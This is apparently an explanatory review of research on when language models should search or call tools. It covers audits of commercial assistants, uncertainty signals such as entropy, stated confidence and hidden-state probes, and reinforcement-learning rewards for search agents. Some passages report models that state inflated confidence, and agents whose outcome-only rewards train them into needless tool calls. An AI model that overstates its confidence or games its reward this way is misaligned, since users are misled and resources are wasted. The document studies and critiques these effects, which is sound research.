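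The new reward lowered the under-search rate from 42.0% to 34.7%, but the over-search rate only from 21.1% to 19.9%. The small drop in over-searching is unsurprising, because the reward doesn't penalise a needless search if the model writes the query confidently. In one example, the researchers asked which country the football club Sul America is in. The model with the original reward reasoned that the answer was probably Brazil but never gave a final answer. The model with the new reward searched and answered "Brazil".

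### An audit of five commercial products

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, October 2026) audits five commercial products using questions sorted by both date and fame. It tests GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast, Mistral Small, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with its vendor's own search tool. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't describe today's best assistants.

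The test has 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are about facts from news articles dated November 17 or 18, 2025, dates the researchers believe are later than every model's cut-off. The other half are about common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question has a fifth option for abstaining, "Not enough information to answer".

The researchers summarise the results in two scores, each of which runs from −1 to 1:

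- **Net Awareness Score (NAS)** = (aware responses − unaware responses) / number of news questions
- **Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS)** = (confident correct responses − wasteful responses) / number of common-knowledge questions

One news question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees, to 125,800 rupees per 10 grams, in India's capital on November 18, 2025. The answer is gold. When a model has a search tool, its response to this question contributes to the NAS as follows:

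| Response | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and answers "gold" | Aware | +1 |
| Searches, then answers wrongly or abstains | Neutral | 0 |
| Answers "gold" without searching, for the right reason | Neutral | 0 |
| Answers "gold" without searching, for another reason | Unaware | −1 |
| Answers wrongly or abstains without searching | Unaware | −1 |

Another language model decides whether the stated reason is right by comparing it with a reference explanation. The tested model loses a point if it abstains without searching, because it had a tool that could have found the answer.

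For the KIS, a response earns a point if the model answers correctly from memory and for the right reason, and loses a point if the model searches or abstains. A wrong answer from memory scores zero, which is higher than the score for a search that finds the right answer. Such mistakes were rare here, since all five models got at least 98.5% of the common-knowledge questions right without a search tool. Unlike Tokens Per Correctness, neither score counts the tokens a search uses.

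The results for the four products whose searches the researchers could detect were:

| Product | Searched on news | Searched on common knowledge | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 mini searched and answered correctly on 77.0% of the news questions, and neither searched nor answered correctly on another 3.0%. Its NAS is 0.770 − 0.030 = 0.74 if every correct answer counts as having the right reason, and 0.72 after the judging model rejects some of the reasons. The judging model affects the KIS much more. Without it, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small would have a KIS between 0.97 and 0.99. The researchers never checked the judging model's verdicts against human ones, so the search rates are more reliable evidence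 than the KIS.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched very selectively, and their searches helped. With a search tool, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the news questions rose from 37% to 83%, and Grok 4 Fast's rose from 24% to 83%.

Mistral Small had the highest KIS because it rarely searched. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it abstained 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and was wrong 20 times. It may have recognised that it lacked the information but not used the tool that could have supplied it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity* likewise found that most failures in its tests arose between a model's internal recognition that it needed a tool and its action. But Mistral Small might just tend to choose the "not enough information" option.

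### How much depends on time words?

A model could do well in the audit by reacting to words like "recent" or "2025", whatever it knows about the subject. Such words appear in 117 of the 200 news questions but in only one of the common-knowledge questions. The researchers therefore divided the news questions by whether they contained one:

| Product | Searched, with a time word | Searched, without one |
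|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

The NAS of the two best products also fell on questions without a time word, from about 0.84 to just under 0.6. Wording clearly influences the decision but can't fully explain it, because GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast still searched on about four-fifths of the news questions without a time word, compared with 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Both products may have responded to unfamiliar names or to details typical of news reports. Kale's questions about changed facts also use words such as "currently", so the high search rates on them may partly reflect wording.

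### Faults in the audit

The audit has several faults, most of which Pathirage and Srijomkwan report themselves. Their code recorded a search by Gemini 2.5 Flash whenever the product returned any response, so Gemini appeared to search on every question, and they excluded its scores from their comparisons. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are also doubtful. It abstained after 79 of its 124 apparent searches on news questions, and in 31 of those cases it said the date was in the future or fictional. The search results may never have reached the step that produced the final answer.

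The products also received different instructions. The researchers meant to tell all of them to search only for current information or for obscure facts outside the model's knowledge, but they mistakenly left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini, which may have made it more likely to search. Grok 4 Fast received the instruction, along with an irrelevant sentence about invoices, and searched about as often as GPT-5 mini. So the instruction can't be the only reason Mistral Small searched so little.

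Language models wrote and checked the questions, and some of the answers are wrong. One answer gives the premiere of a television series as Sunday, November 18, 2025, but that date was a Tuesday. One question asks when Monster Beverage's stock reached its highest price of the past year, and the answer was certain to be right only on the day the article was published. Some questions refer to "the article" without identifying it, so no search could answer them. The two best products searched and then abstained on about 12% of news questions, and these flaws probably explain some of those cases.

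The news questions did not always require a search either. Without a search tool, the models that chose to answer were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four substantive options. For example, a model that knows roughly what gold costs could work out the answer to the question about precious metals. Sorting questions by date can therefore label a search as necessary when it isn't, or as needless when it would be useful.

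Each product also answered each question only once per condition. The gap between Mistral Small and the two best products is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast could be.

### What the companies document

Anthropic gives the most detail about what should lead its models to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, lists these cases:

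| Claude searches for | Claude answers directly |
|---|---|
| Recent events, news or announcements | Established facts, mathematics, basic science and coding concepts |
| Current prices, rates, scores or statistics | Creative writing or brainstorming |
| Facts about organisations, people or products that might have changed | Analysis of material already in the conversation |
| Requests to look something up | Greetings and other conversational turns |

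These criteria concern the type of request and how quickly the facts change. Apart from a general reference to information outside the training data, the page has no criterion for old but obscure facts, which gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a lot of trouble in Kale's test. The model searched on 87% of those questions anyway. In the page's sample response, Claude searches for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, which is surely an established fact.

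OpenAI's guide to its web search tool gives no such list and states only that the model can choose whether to search based on the content of the prompt. In Chat Completions, an older way of connecting to OpenAI's models, the search model looks something up before every response.

Google's documentation comes closest to stating the decision rule. It describes Gemini as determining whether a Google search can improve the answer, but doesn't explain how. In 2024, Google said that not every query needs a search and offered developers a more explicit control called dynamic retrieval. Developers could set the threshold for searching on a scale from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.3, according to The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing*. Google's current page doesn't describe such a threshold.

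Developers can also influence the decision through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Anthropic notes that these can make Claude search more readily or prefer to answer directly. To see how much such instructions matter, Amani and colleagues took system prompts for three OpenAI models that other people had reverse-engineered and posted online. They gave each model the search instructions of the others and repeated the test with 1,000 prompts:

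| Model | Own instructions | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 140 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 417 | 407 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 634 | 478 | 634 |

With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched on about a quarter fewer prompts, but it still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the models themselves, although the reverse-engineered instructions may not match the real ones exactly.

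Outsiders cannot fully check the instructions behind the Claude apps either. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* page includes a version used in some chats with web search off, but not the versions used with search on. Independent tests of behaviour also lag behind the products. The newest OpenAI model in these comparisons is GPT-5.3-chat, from March 2026, but OpenAI's guide now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for new search applications.

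## How can a system tell whether the model already knows the answer?

Developers' instructions can change how often a model searches, but they don't show which facts it remembers. To estimate that, a system needs a signal, which is a number computed for each question that tracks how likely the model is to be right from memory. The system compares this number with a threshold and searches if the model seems too unsure. The signal can come from the question, from what the model writes, or from the calculations inside the model.

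Researchers often rate signals by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a signal shows more uncertainty about a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong than about a randomly chosen question it gets right. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

### How well known is the subject?

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the popularity of a question's subject to decide whether to retrieve. *AQA* (2024), a paper on choosing among question-answering strategies, describes it as the first work to make that decision question by question. Mallen, Asai and colleagues started from the idea that models remember best what the web discusses most, and they measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and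 turned them into about 14,000 questions such as "In what city was [subject] born?" The collection, PopQA, covers 16 kinds of fact and includes many obscure subjects.

GPT-3, one of the strongest models of the time, answered 35% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo 6B, a much smaller model, answered 15% of those correctly. Larger models had mainly learned more about popular subjects.

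For each kind of fact, the researchers then chose the popularity threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set of practice questions. The system retrieved a passage for subjects below the threshold and used memory for the rest. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write some of the background passages, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than the best version that treated all questions alike.

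The right popularity threshold depends on the model. Small models could answer so few questions from memory that the rule had them retrieve almost every time. *When to Retrieve* (2024) repeated the method with a small model, Llama-2 7B, which retrieved for 99.86% of questions. The paper also criticizes the method for relying on popularity scores, which it describes as specific to PopQA. But a system can look up page views for the names in any question, as Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) later did in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*.

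A more basic weakness is that some facts about a famous subject can be obscure. A model may know where a composer was born but not who taught him the violin. Conversely, models did well at naming the country a place is in even when the place was obscure, probably because they could guess from its name.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token it writes has a low probability, the model may be unsure. In FLARE (2023), when a token's probability falls below a threshold, the system retrieves passages and uses them to rewrite the text, then continues until the next low-probability token. DRAGIN (2024) works similarly but ignores common words such as "the", and builds its search query from the words that most influenced the low-probability token.

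In Self-RAG, the model requests evidence by writing a special marker. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes this marker as an explicit expression of uncertainty. However, the model learned when to write the marker from examples that may not match what it knows.

Low probability can reflect uncertainty about wording instead of facts. A model that is certain someone was born in Ghent may still split probability between starting its answer with "Ghent" and "She", or between two spellings of the same name.

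### Do repeated answers agree?

A system can avoid some of these problems by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and comparing the answers. A common measure of disagreement is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that give a particular response, and the sum runs over the different responses. Suppose a model gives ten answers about a painter's birthplace, nine of them "Ghent" and one "Bruges". The entropy is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47 bits. For a second painter, the model names one city four times and two others three times each, which gives 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.521, or about 1.57 bits. If the threshold for searching is 1 bit, the system answers the first question from memory and searches for the second.

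| How ten answers split | Entropy (bits) | Action at a threshold of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | Answer |
| 9 and 1 | 0.47 | Answer |
| 4, 3 and 3 | 1.57 | Search |
| All different | 3.32 | Search |

The same rule would have caught DeepSeek-V3's mistakes about Kalai's birthday, since three different dates in three attempts have an entropy of 1.58 bits.

The calculation needs to count answers that mean the same thing as one answer. If the nine correct answers about the first painter were split evenly among "Ghent", "Ghent, Belgium" and "the city of Ghent", counting them separately would raise the entropy to 1.90 bits and trigger a needless search. A measure called semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before counting them. Lexical similarity, a cruder alternative, measures how much the wording of the answers overlaps.

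Agreement also fails on questions with several right answers. Asked to name a novel by Dickens, a model might give ten different titles, all correct. The failure is more serious when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, perhaps because it has confused two people with similar names. The entropy is zero, and more samples will not reveal the mistake. Rowen (2024) looks for such errors by comparing answers in English and Chinese, and from different models, but it needs dozens of model calls per question.

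### Can the model say how sure it is?

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works even when a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) used three services that did not reveal them in July 2026, with models listed as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a provisional answer to 3,000 questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and asked the model for a new answer.

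The models were overconfident. Their average confidence was 85%, 88% and 66%, but only 36%, 38% and 23% of their answers, respectively, exactly matched the reference. Exact matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently, so the real gap is smaller, though probably still large.

A threshold can work even when a model's confidence scores are inflated, as long as they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But on practice questions, the best threshold for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 1.0, which meant retrieving unless the model reported complete certainty. GPT-5.5 rarely did, so its system retrieved for at least 95.8% of the questions in each of the six collections.

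Sah and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference:

| Method | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

Using the model's confidence to decide when to search cut the number of retrieved passages by a fifth but raised token use by 28%, because asking for the confidence took an extra model call. F1 was 0.016 higher than with always retrieving, but that is weak evidence that the system chose well when to search. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA collection, GPT-5.5's system retrieved for all 500 questions, as the always-retrieve system did, yet scored 0.015 higher. Across all six collections, it hardly ever skipped a search, but its average gain was 0.016, the same as the overall average.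 Differences in the prompts or chance probably account for much of that gain.

### What changes with reasoning models?

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, which could make their confidence more or less informative. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 17 tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. With a small or moderate number of samples, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between samples did. Combining the two worked best. With only two samples, this raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average and beat either signal alone, even when that signal used many more samples.

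These signals were strongest in mathematics, where reasoning models receive much of their training, and weaker in science and the humanities. This makes them less useful for deciding when to search, because questions that need a search are more often about facts than calculations.

A gap in a reasoning model's knowledge may also appear long after it starts reasoning. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) describes chains of 12,000 to 25,000 tokens and a method that checks for uncertainty at the end of each step. The model rates its confidence in its current conclusion from 0 to 100, and the method combines this rating with two other measures. The confidence rating had an AUROC of 0.83 on open-weight models. A substitute predictor, trained on whether the next step revised or expressed doubt about the current one, reached only 0.71 but kept most of the benefit of well-timed retrieval.

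### Classifying the question

Adaptive-RAG (2024) uses a smaller language model to classify each question by difficulty before the main model begins. Depending on the difficulty, the system retrieves nothing, retrieves once or retrieves repeatedly. For repeated retrieval it uses IRCoT, an earlier method that searches for new passages after each reasoning step, with the model's latest sentence as the query, until the model reaches an answer.

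This approach can recognise that "Where was the director of this film born?" requires two facts. It is less reliable at predicting whether the model knows them, because two questions can have the same form and differ only in how obscure the names are. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the classifier's AUROC for predicting whether the main model knew the answer was 0.49, no better than chance. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions combine several facts, the AUROC was 0.71.

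### A comparison of 35 methods

Those two figures come from *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* by Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues (2025), the broadest comparison of these signals. The team tested eight published systems and 27 simpler uncertainty measures on six sets of 500 questions. Every method used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same search engine over Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

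Three of the collections mostly ask for a single fact, and the other three require several. The accuracy figures below are averages over each group of three. The numbers of searches and model calls are averages per question over all six.

| Method | Accuracy, single fact | Accuracy, several facts | Searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 41.9% | 23.7% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always retrieve once | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
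| Highest token entropy | 48.9% | 29.7% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Lexical similarity | 49.2% | 29.5% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 29.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 33.6% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| IRCoT | 45.1% | 34.3% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Rowen (full version) | 44.9% | 30.0% | 7.7 | 60.8 |
| Ideal predictor | 56.8% | 37.5% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

On single-fact questions, the simple measures matched or beat every elaborate system with far fewer calls. The highest token entropy, for example, requires only one draft answer. The system computes the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token and retrieves if the largest value is too high.

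Elaborate systems such as FLARE and DRAGIN had little to gain from their extra steps, because they start from the same token probabilities as the simple measures and a single-fact question usually calls for only one decision about whether to search. DRAGIN's AUROC for whether the model knew the answer averaged about 0.52 across the six collections, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.68 for average token entropy. Its good accuracy therefore came from searching often and writing good queries rather than from recognising what the model knew.

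On questions that require several facts, DRAGIN and IRCoT scored more than 4 points higher than the simple measures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the simple measures perform comparably here too, which is generous. IRCoT has no measure of confidence, so its advantage must come from searching repeatedly, which systems using the simple measures never do.

The comparison also favoured the simple measures in two ways. The researchers fitted thresholds or classifiers for these measures to each collection and reported the best classifier, while the published systems kept their original settings. The counts of model calls also seem to treat a batch of sampled answers as one call, since lexical similarity requires several answers to compare, yet its count is always about one plus the number of searches. Measures based on token probabilities therefore save more computation than the table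 shows.

No method came close to the ideal predictor, which answers from memory exactly when the model would be right and retrieves otherwise. On single-fact questions, lexical similarity gained 1.9 points over always retrieving, about a fifth of the ideal predictor's 9.5-point gain. On the harder questions, it gained almost nothing.

### Do the signals judge questions or whole collections?

Marina and colleagues, an overlapping team, repeated the experiment with signals that don't involve the main model. They used 27 features, including page views, how often a name appears in a large body of text, and the type of question. A system can compute most of these in advance, so it needs no extra model calls. On each collection, at least one group of features came within about 1.5 points of the best uncertainty measure they tested.

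But their classifiers often made the same choice for nearly every question in a collection. The classifier based on word and name frequency chose retrieval for 96% of questions in Natural Questions (Google searches) and 99% in SQuAD (questions written from Wikipedia passages), but only 4% in TriviaQA. Always retrieving raised accuracy on the first two and lowered it on TriviaQA, from 63.6% to 61.0%, so a classifier could do well by learning which collection a question resembled. Similarly, the uncertainty measures led to retrieval for at least 95% of SQuAD questions and no more than 30% of TriviaQA questions.

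A deployed assistant receives a mix of questions that aren't sorted into collections. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted the uncertainty measures to one collection and used them on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the measures became noticeably worse at identifying which questions the model could answer from memory and tended to trigger more retrieval.

They also tested the measures on 1,659 factual questions from users of a commercial system, with answers that annotators had rated for usefulness from 0 to 1. Always retrieving from the web scored 0.736, close to the ideal predictor's 0.743, while answering from memory scored 0.442. The ideal predictor needed searches for only 48% of the questions. Using average token entropy to decide when to search led to searches for a similar share, 42%, but scored only 0.601 because the searches were for the wrong questions. Another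 measure kept the score at 0.728 but avoided only 9% of searches. When searching is this reliable, using a weak signal to skip searches can reduce answer quality by more than the saved searches are worth.

### Reading the model's internal states

As a model processes a question, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. These may contain information about the model's knowledge that never appears in its answer. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect this information.

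Sun and colleagues built such a probe for each of six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model attempt 900 tasks without tools and labeled the tasks it failed as needing a tool. They then recorded the model's hidden states at the end of each task's text, before it wrote anything, and trained a linear classifier on these states to predict the failures. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96.

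The models were much worse at using this information. Telling them to reason about whether they needed a tool reduced needless calls but also useful ones. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described tool calls without making them.

The researchers therefore used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply. If the probe predicted failure, they inserted a sentence stating that the model would use a tool. Otherwise, they inserted one stating that it would solve the task directly. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. With Search-o1, a search agent, the method cut calls by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

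The AUROCs are high partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The easy factual questions are about things like the capital of France, while the hard ones are about invented people and events. A probe could separate these by detecting unfamiliar names, without detecting whether the model knows a particular fact about a real person. On tasks of medium difficulty, the AUROCs were lower but still between 0.83 and 0.91. Even those tasks mix facts with arithmetic and code, so a probe could do fairly well by distinguishing between kinds of task.

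Results on ordinary questions are less consistent. SeaKR (2024) samples several answers and measures how much the model's internal states agree. In the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, it had the highest AUROC of the methods they examined closely on TriviaQA (0.78) and SQuAD (0.77), but its AUROC on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Agreement between internal states may show that the model recognises the names in a question without showing that it can connect the facts about them.

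Probes can also detect what a model is about to do. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* trained a second probe to predict whether the model would call a tool, and found this signal across most layers and positions in the text. With both probes, a developer could notice when a model shows signs of needing a tool but is about to answer without one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) similarly probes agents, using the hidden states of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B before each action. Probing requires access to a model's weights, so customers of a closed model depend on its developer to do it.

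### Will a search help?

All of these signals try to estimate p, the model's chance of being right from memory. The decision also depends on r, its chance of being right after searching, and early evidence already showed how far the two can come apart. Mallen and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers to PopQA with and without a retrieved passage:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
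| **Right from memory** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong from memory** | 17% | 49% |

GPT-3 answered 66% of the questions wrong from memory, and retrieval corrected only about a quarter of those answers. The retrieved passage contained the right answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but for only 11% of those that GPT-3 got wrong both with and without retrieval. Even a perfect measure of what GPT-3 knew would not have shown whether the search engine would find a passage containing the answer.

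The ideal predictor in the 2025 comparison has the same limitation. On Natural Questions, it retrieved for the 55% of questions that the model answered incorrectly from memory. Retrieval raised accuracy from 44.6% to 60.8%, correcting the answers to 16.2% of all questions. About seven in ten searches therefore made no difference to accuracy, and a system that also had to limit its searches would need to avoid those.

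A model's confidence helps predict whether a search will improve its answer, because a search can't correct an answer that is already right. Sah and colleagues found that retrieval improved 35% of answers, and that low stated confidence predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.63. This is better than chance, but a system relying on stated confidence would still often search when it doesn't help and fail to search when it would.

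Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tried to predict directly how much retrieval would improve an answer. They tested two small open models on three collections and measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the actual change in answer quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Predictions based on statistics about the words in the question were nearly useless, with correlations of about 0 to 0.1.

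Their internal-state method did much better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.61. It runs the model on the question twice, once without retrieved passages and once with five. It predicts the quality of each answer from that run's hidden states, and the ratio of the two predictions gives the expected gain from retrieval. Unlike Sun and colleagues' probe, this method also adjusts the model with small trained add-ons, so it does more than read information already in the model. A classifier that could read the passages and both finished answers did best, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.89.

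The better predictors all need the retrieved passages, so they can't prevent an unnecessary search. They can only keep a bad passage from making the answer worse. To decide before searching, a system would have to predict what the search engine will find. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* roughly estimates this as part of its score by checking how well the searchable documents cover the names in the current step.

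## How can training teach a model to search only when it needs to?

A rule outside the model uses the signals in the previous section to decide when to search. Developers can also train the model to make this decision itself, usually with reinforcement learning. Nobody shows the model when to search, so what it learns depends on which attempts earn a reward.

### How Search-R1 learns

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, developed the method that most later work builds on. One rollout, or complete attempt at a question, goes like this:

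1. The model reads the question, with instructions to reason first and to search if it lacks some knowledge. It may search as often as it wants, up to a limit on the number of actions.
2. When the model writes a query between two markers, the program pauses it, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text.
3. The model continues from there and either searches again or writes a final answer.
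4. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

This is an outcome-only reward, because only the final answer affects it. Training adjusts the model only on the words it wrote itself, not on the passages it retrieved. When the retrieved passages were included, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

The method improved the answers. Across seven collections of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model was right an average of 43.1% of the time, compared with 30.4% when it always searched once and 18.1% when it answered from memory. The number of searches and the reward both rose during training, so at least some of the extra searching was useful.

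### Two correct rollouts

Suppose a model attempts the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" twice. On the first attempt, it answers "George Eliot" without searching. On the second, it searches four times and then gives the same answer. Search-R1 gives both attempts a reward of 1.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, turns rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each rollout:

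advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If the two rollouts make up the whole group, both have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the group also includes two rollouts with wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1, and training encourages the one with four searches as much as the one with none.

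Training on harder questions encourages searching. If rollouts that search are right more often, training makes searching more likely, which can lead the model to search on easy questions too. Easy questions don't correct this, because when every rollout in a group is right, the advantages are all zero. In the decision rule, the cost c is zero, so a search is worth making if it improves the chance of a right answer even slightly.

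Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a search agent with an outcome-only reward. After 50 training steps, almost every rollout included a search. Later in training, about half of the agent's searches came after it had already found enough evidence. They also tested three models trained this way on questions the models could answer from memory, and all three searched on every question.

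### The Tool-Overuse Illusion

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (April 2026), Zeng, You and colleagues studied the same problem with a different tool. They gave models mathematics problems and the option to run Python code. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The researchers first tested 16 models on GSM8K without the tool, eight times per problem. They classed a problem as easy for a model if it was right at least half the time. They then let the models use the tool and recorded what happened on the easy problems:

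| Models | Tool calls per easy problem | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 0.53 | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Four models trained to use tools by reinforcement learning | 1.42 | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Six other open models | 0.86 | 95.8% | 81.3% |

The drop of 14.5 points in the last row comes mostly from two small Llama models, which lost 28 and 49 points. Both also did worse with the tool on hard problems, so they were probably bad at using it. The other four open models lost 2.5 points on average. Sorting the problems by the models' scores without the tool also inflates those scores on easy problems, because a problem can land in the easy group through luck. Still, 14 of the 16 models did worse on easy problems with the tool, and some of the losses are too large to be luck. Gemini 3 fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on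 easy problems, although the tool raised its accuracy on hard ones from 11.9% to 62.9%.

The researchers measured more finely what a model can do alone by having it answer each problem 1,024 times without the tool. The share of right answers estimates p, the model's chance of being right unaided. The researchers then gave the model eight attempts at each problem with the tool and counted its calls. A model that used the tool sensibly would make fewer calls as p rose, but the number of calls wasn't consistently related to p. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time unaided. When p was below 20%, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often didn't use the tool at all.

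Zeng and colleagues call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that models misjudge what they know, but the counts don't prove that. A model might recognise that it can solve a problem and still call the tool because its training never penalised calls. Sun and colleagues' probes, described earlier, give some support to this explanation, since they detected a need for tools that the models often failed to act on.

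### How much of the overuse comes from training?

The paper links reinforcement learning to a 65% increase in tool use. This figure comes from the table above, where the four models trained to use tools made an average of 1.42 calls per easy problem and the other open models made 0.86. It compares different models instead of following one model through training, and it depends heavily on ReTool-32B, which made 3.09 calls. Without it, the trained models average 0.87 calls, almost the same as the others.

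Following a single model through training gives better evidence. During reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per AIME problem. This exceeded the researchers' estimate of the most calls it could reasonably need, based on its correct answers before this stage. But the model also became much better at these hard problems, so some of the extra calls must have been useful.

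Zeng and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the overuse. The first, preference training, uses pairs of attempts at the same GSM8K problem, one with at most one tool call and the other with many, and makes the first kind more likely relative to the second. ReTool-32B's calls fell by 82.8%, and its accuracy on the three test sets rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by only 22.7%. ReTool-32B's calls also fell less on the harder 2025 AIME problems, from 3.1 to 2.5, which is what one would want because the tool is more useful there.

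The second remedy is a balanced reward, in which a right answer scores 1 point minus 0.05 for each tool call and a wrong answer scores −1. The *Middlemarch* rollouts would then score 1.00 and 0.80, so training would favour the one without searches. This reward is close to the decision rule with L = 1 and c = 0.05, which makes a call worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by about 2.5 percentage points.

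With this reward, average calls across the three test sets fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy fell by about a point for the smaller model and rose by about a point for the larger. But the paper's appendix reports that with more randomness in the sampling, the smaller model's calls fell only from 5.11 to 4.72, although its accuracy improved. The size of the reduction therefore seems to depend on the training settings.

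All of these experiments are about mathematics, and Zeng and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to search engines. The argument about outcome-only rewards still applies, because it doesn't depend on the tool, and Tang and colleagues observed the same behaviour in search agents. The percentages may differ for search, because a search can return irrelevant or false text, whereas a calculation in Python returns the same result every time.

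### Earlier rewards for search agents

Researchers had started to adjust the rewards for search agents in 2025. In one such system, IKEA, a right answer earns less the more searches it took, according to the survey by Lin and colleagues:

reward for a right answer = k × (1 − searches / maximum searches)

Here k is the full reward. With a maximum of five searches, the *Middlemarch* rollouts would earn k and 0.2k. A wrong answer from memory earns nothing, but a wrong answer after a search has its own reward, so training can treat the two differently. According to Li and colleagues, IKEA also trains the model on a balanced mix of questions it can answer from memory and questions that require a search.

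*R1-Searcher++* (2025) instructs the model to prefer its own knowledge and to mark answers from memory separately from searches. Li and colleagues report that its reward also includes a penalty based on comparing the rollouts in a group. The system also rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them, then trains the model on them so that it needs fewer searches later. This suits facts that never change, but other memorised facts can go out of date. *SOAR* (2026), from October, also has the model label the information it uses as internal or external.

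HiPRAG judges each step separately. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, who also wrote *Search Wisely*, put each of the agent's queries to the model as a question on its own, without search. If the answer matches what the agent concluded after searching, the search was needless. For steps without a search, another language model checks the facts and reasoning, and an error counts as a missing search. A rollout with a right answer in the right format then earns:

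reward = 1 + 0.4 × (good steps / all steps)

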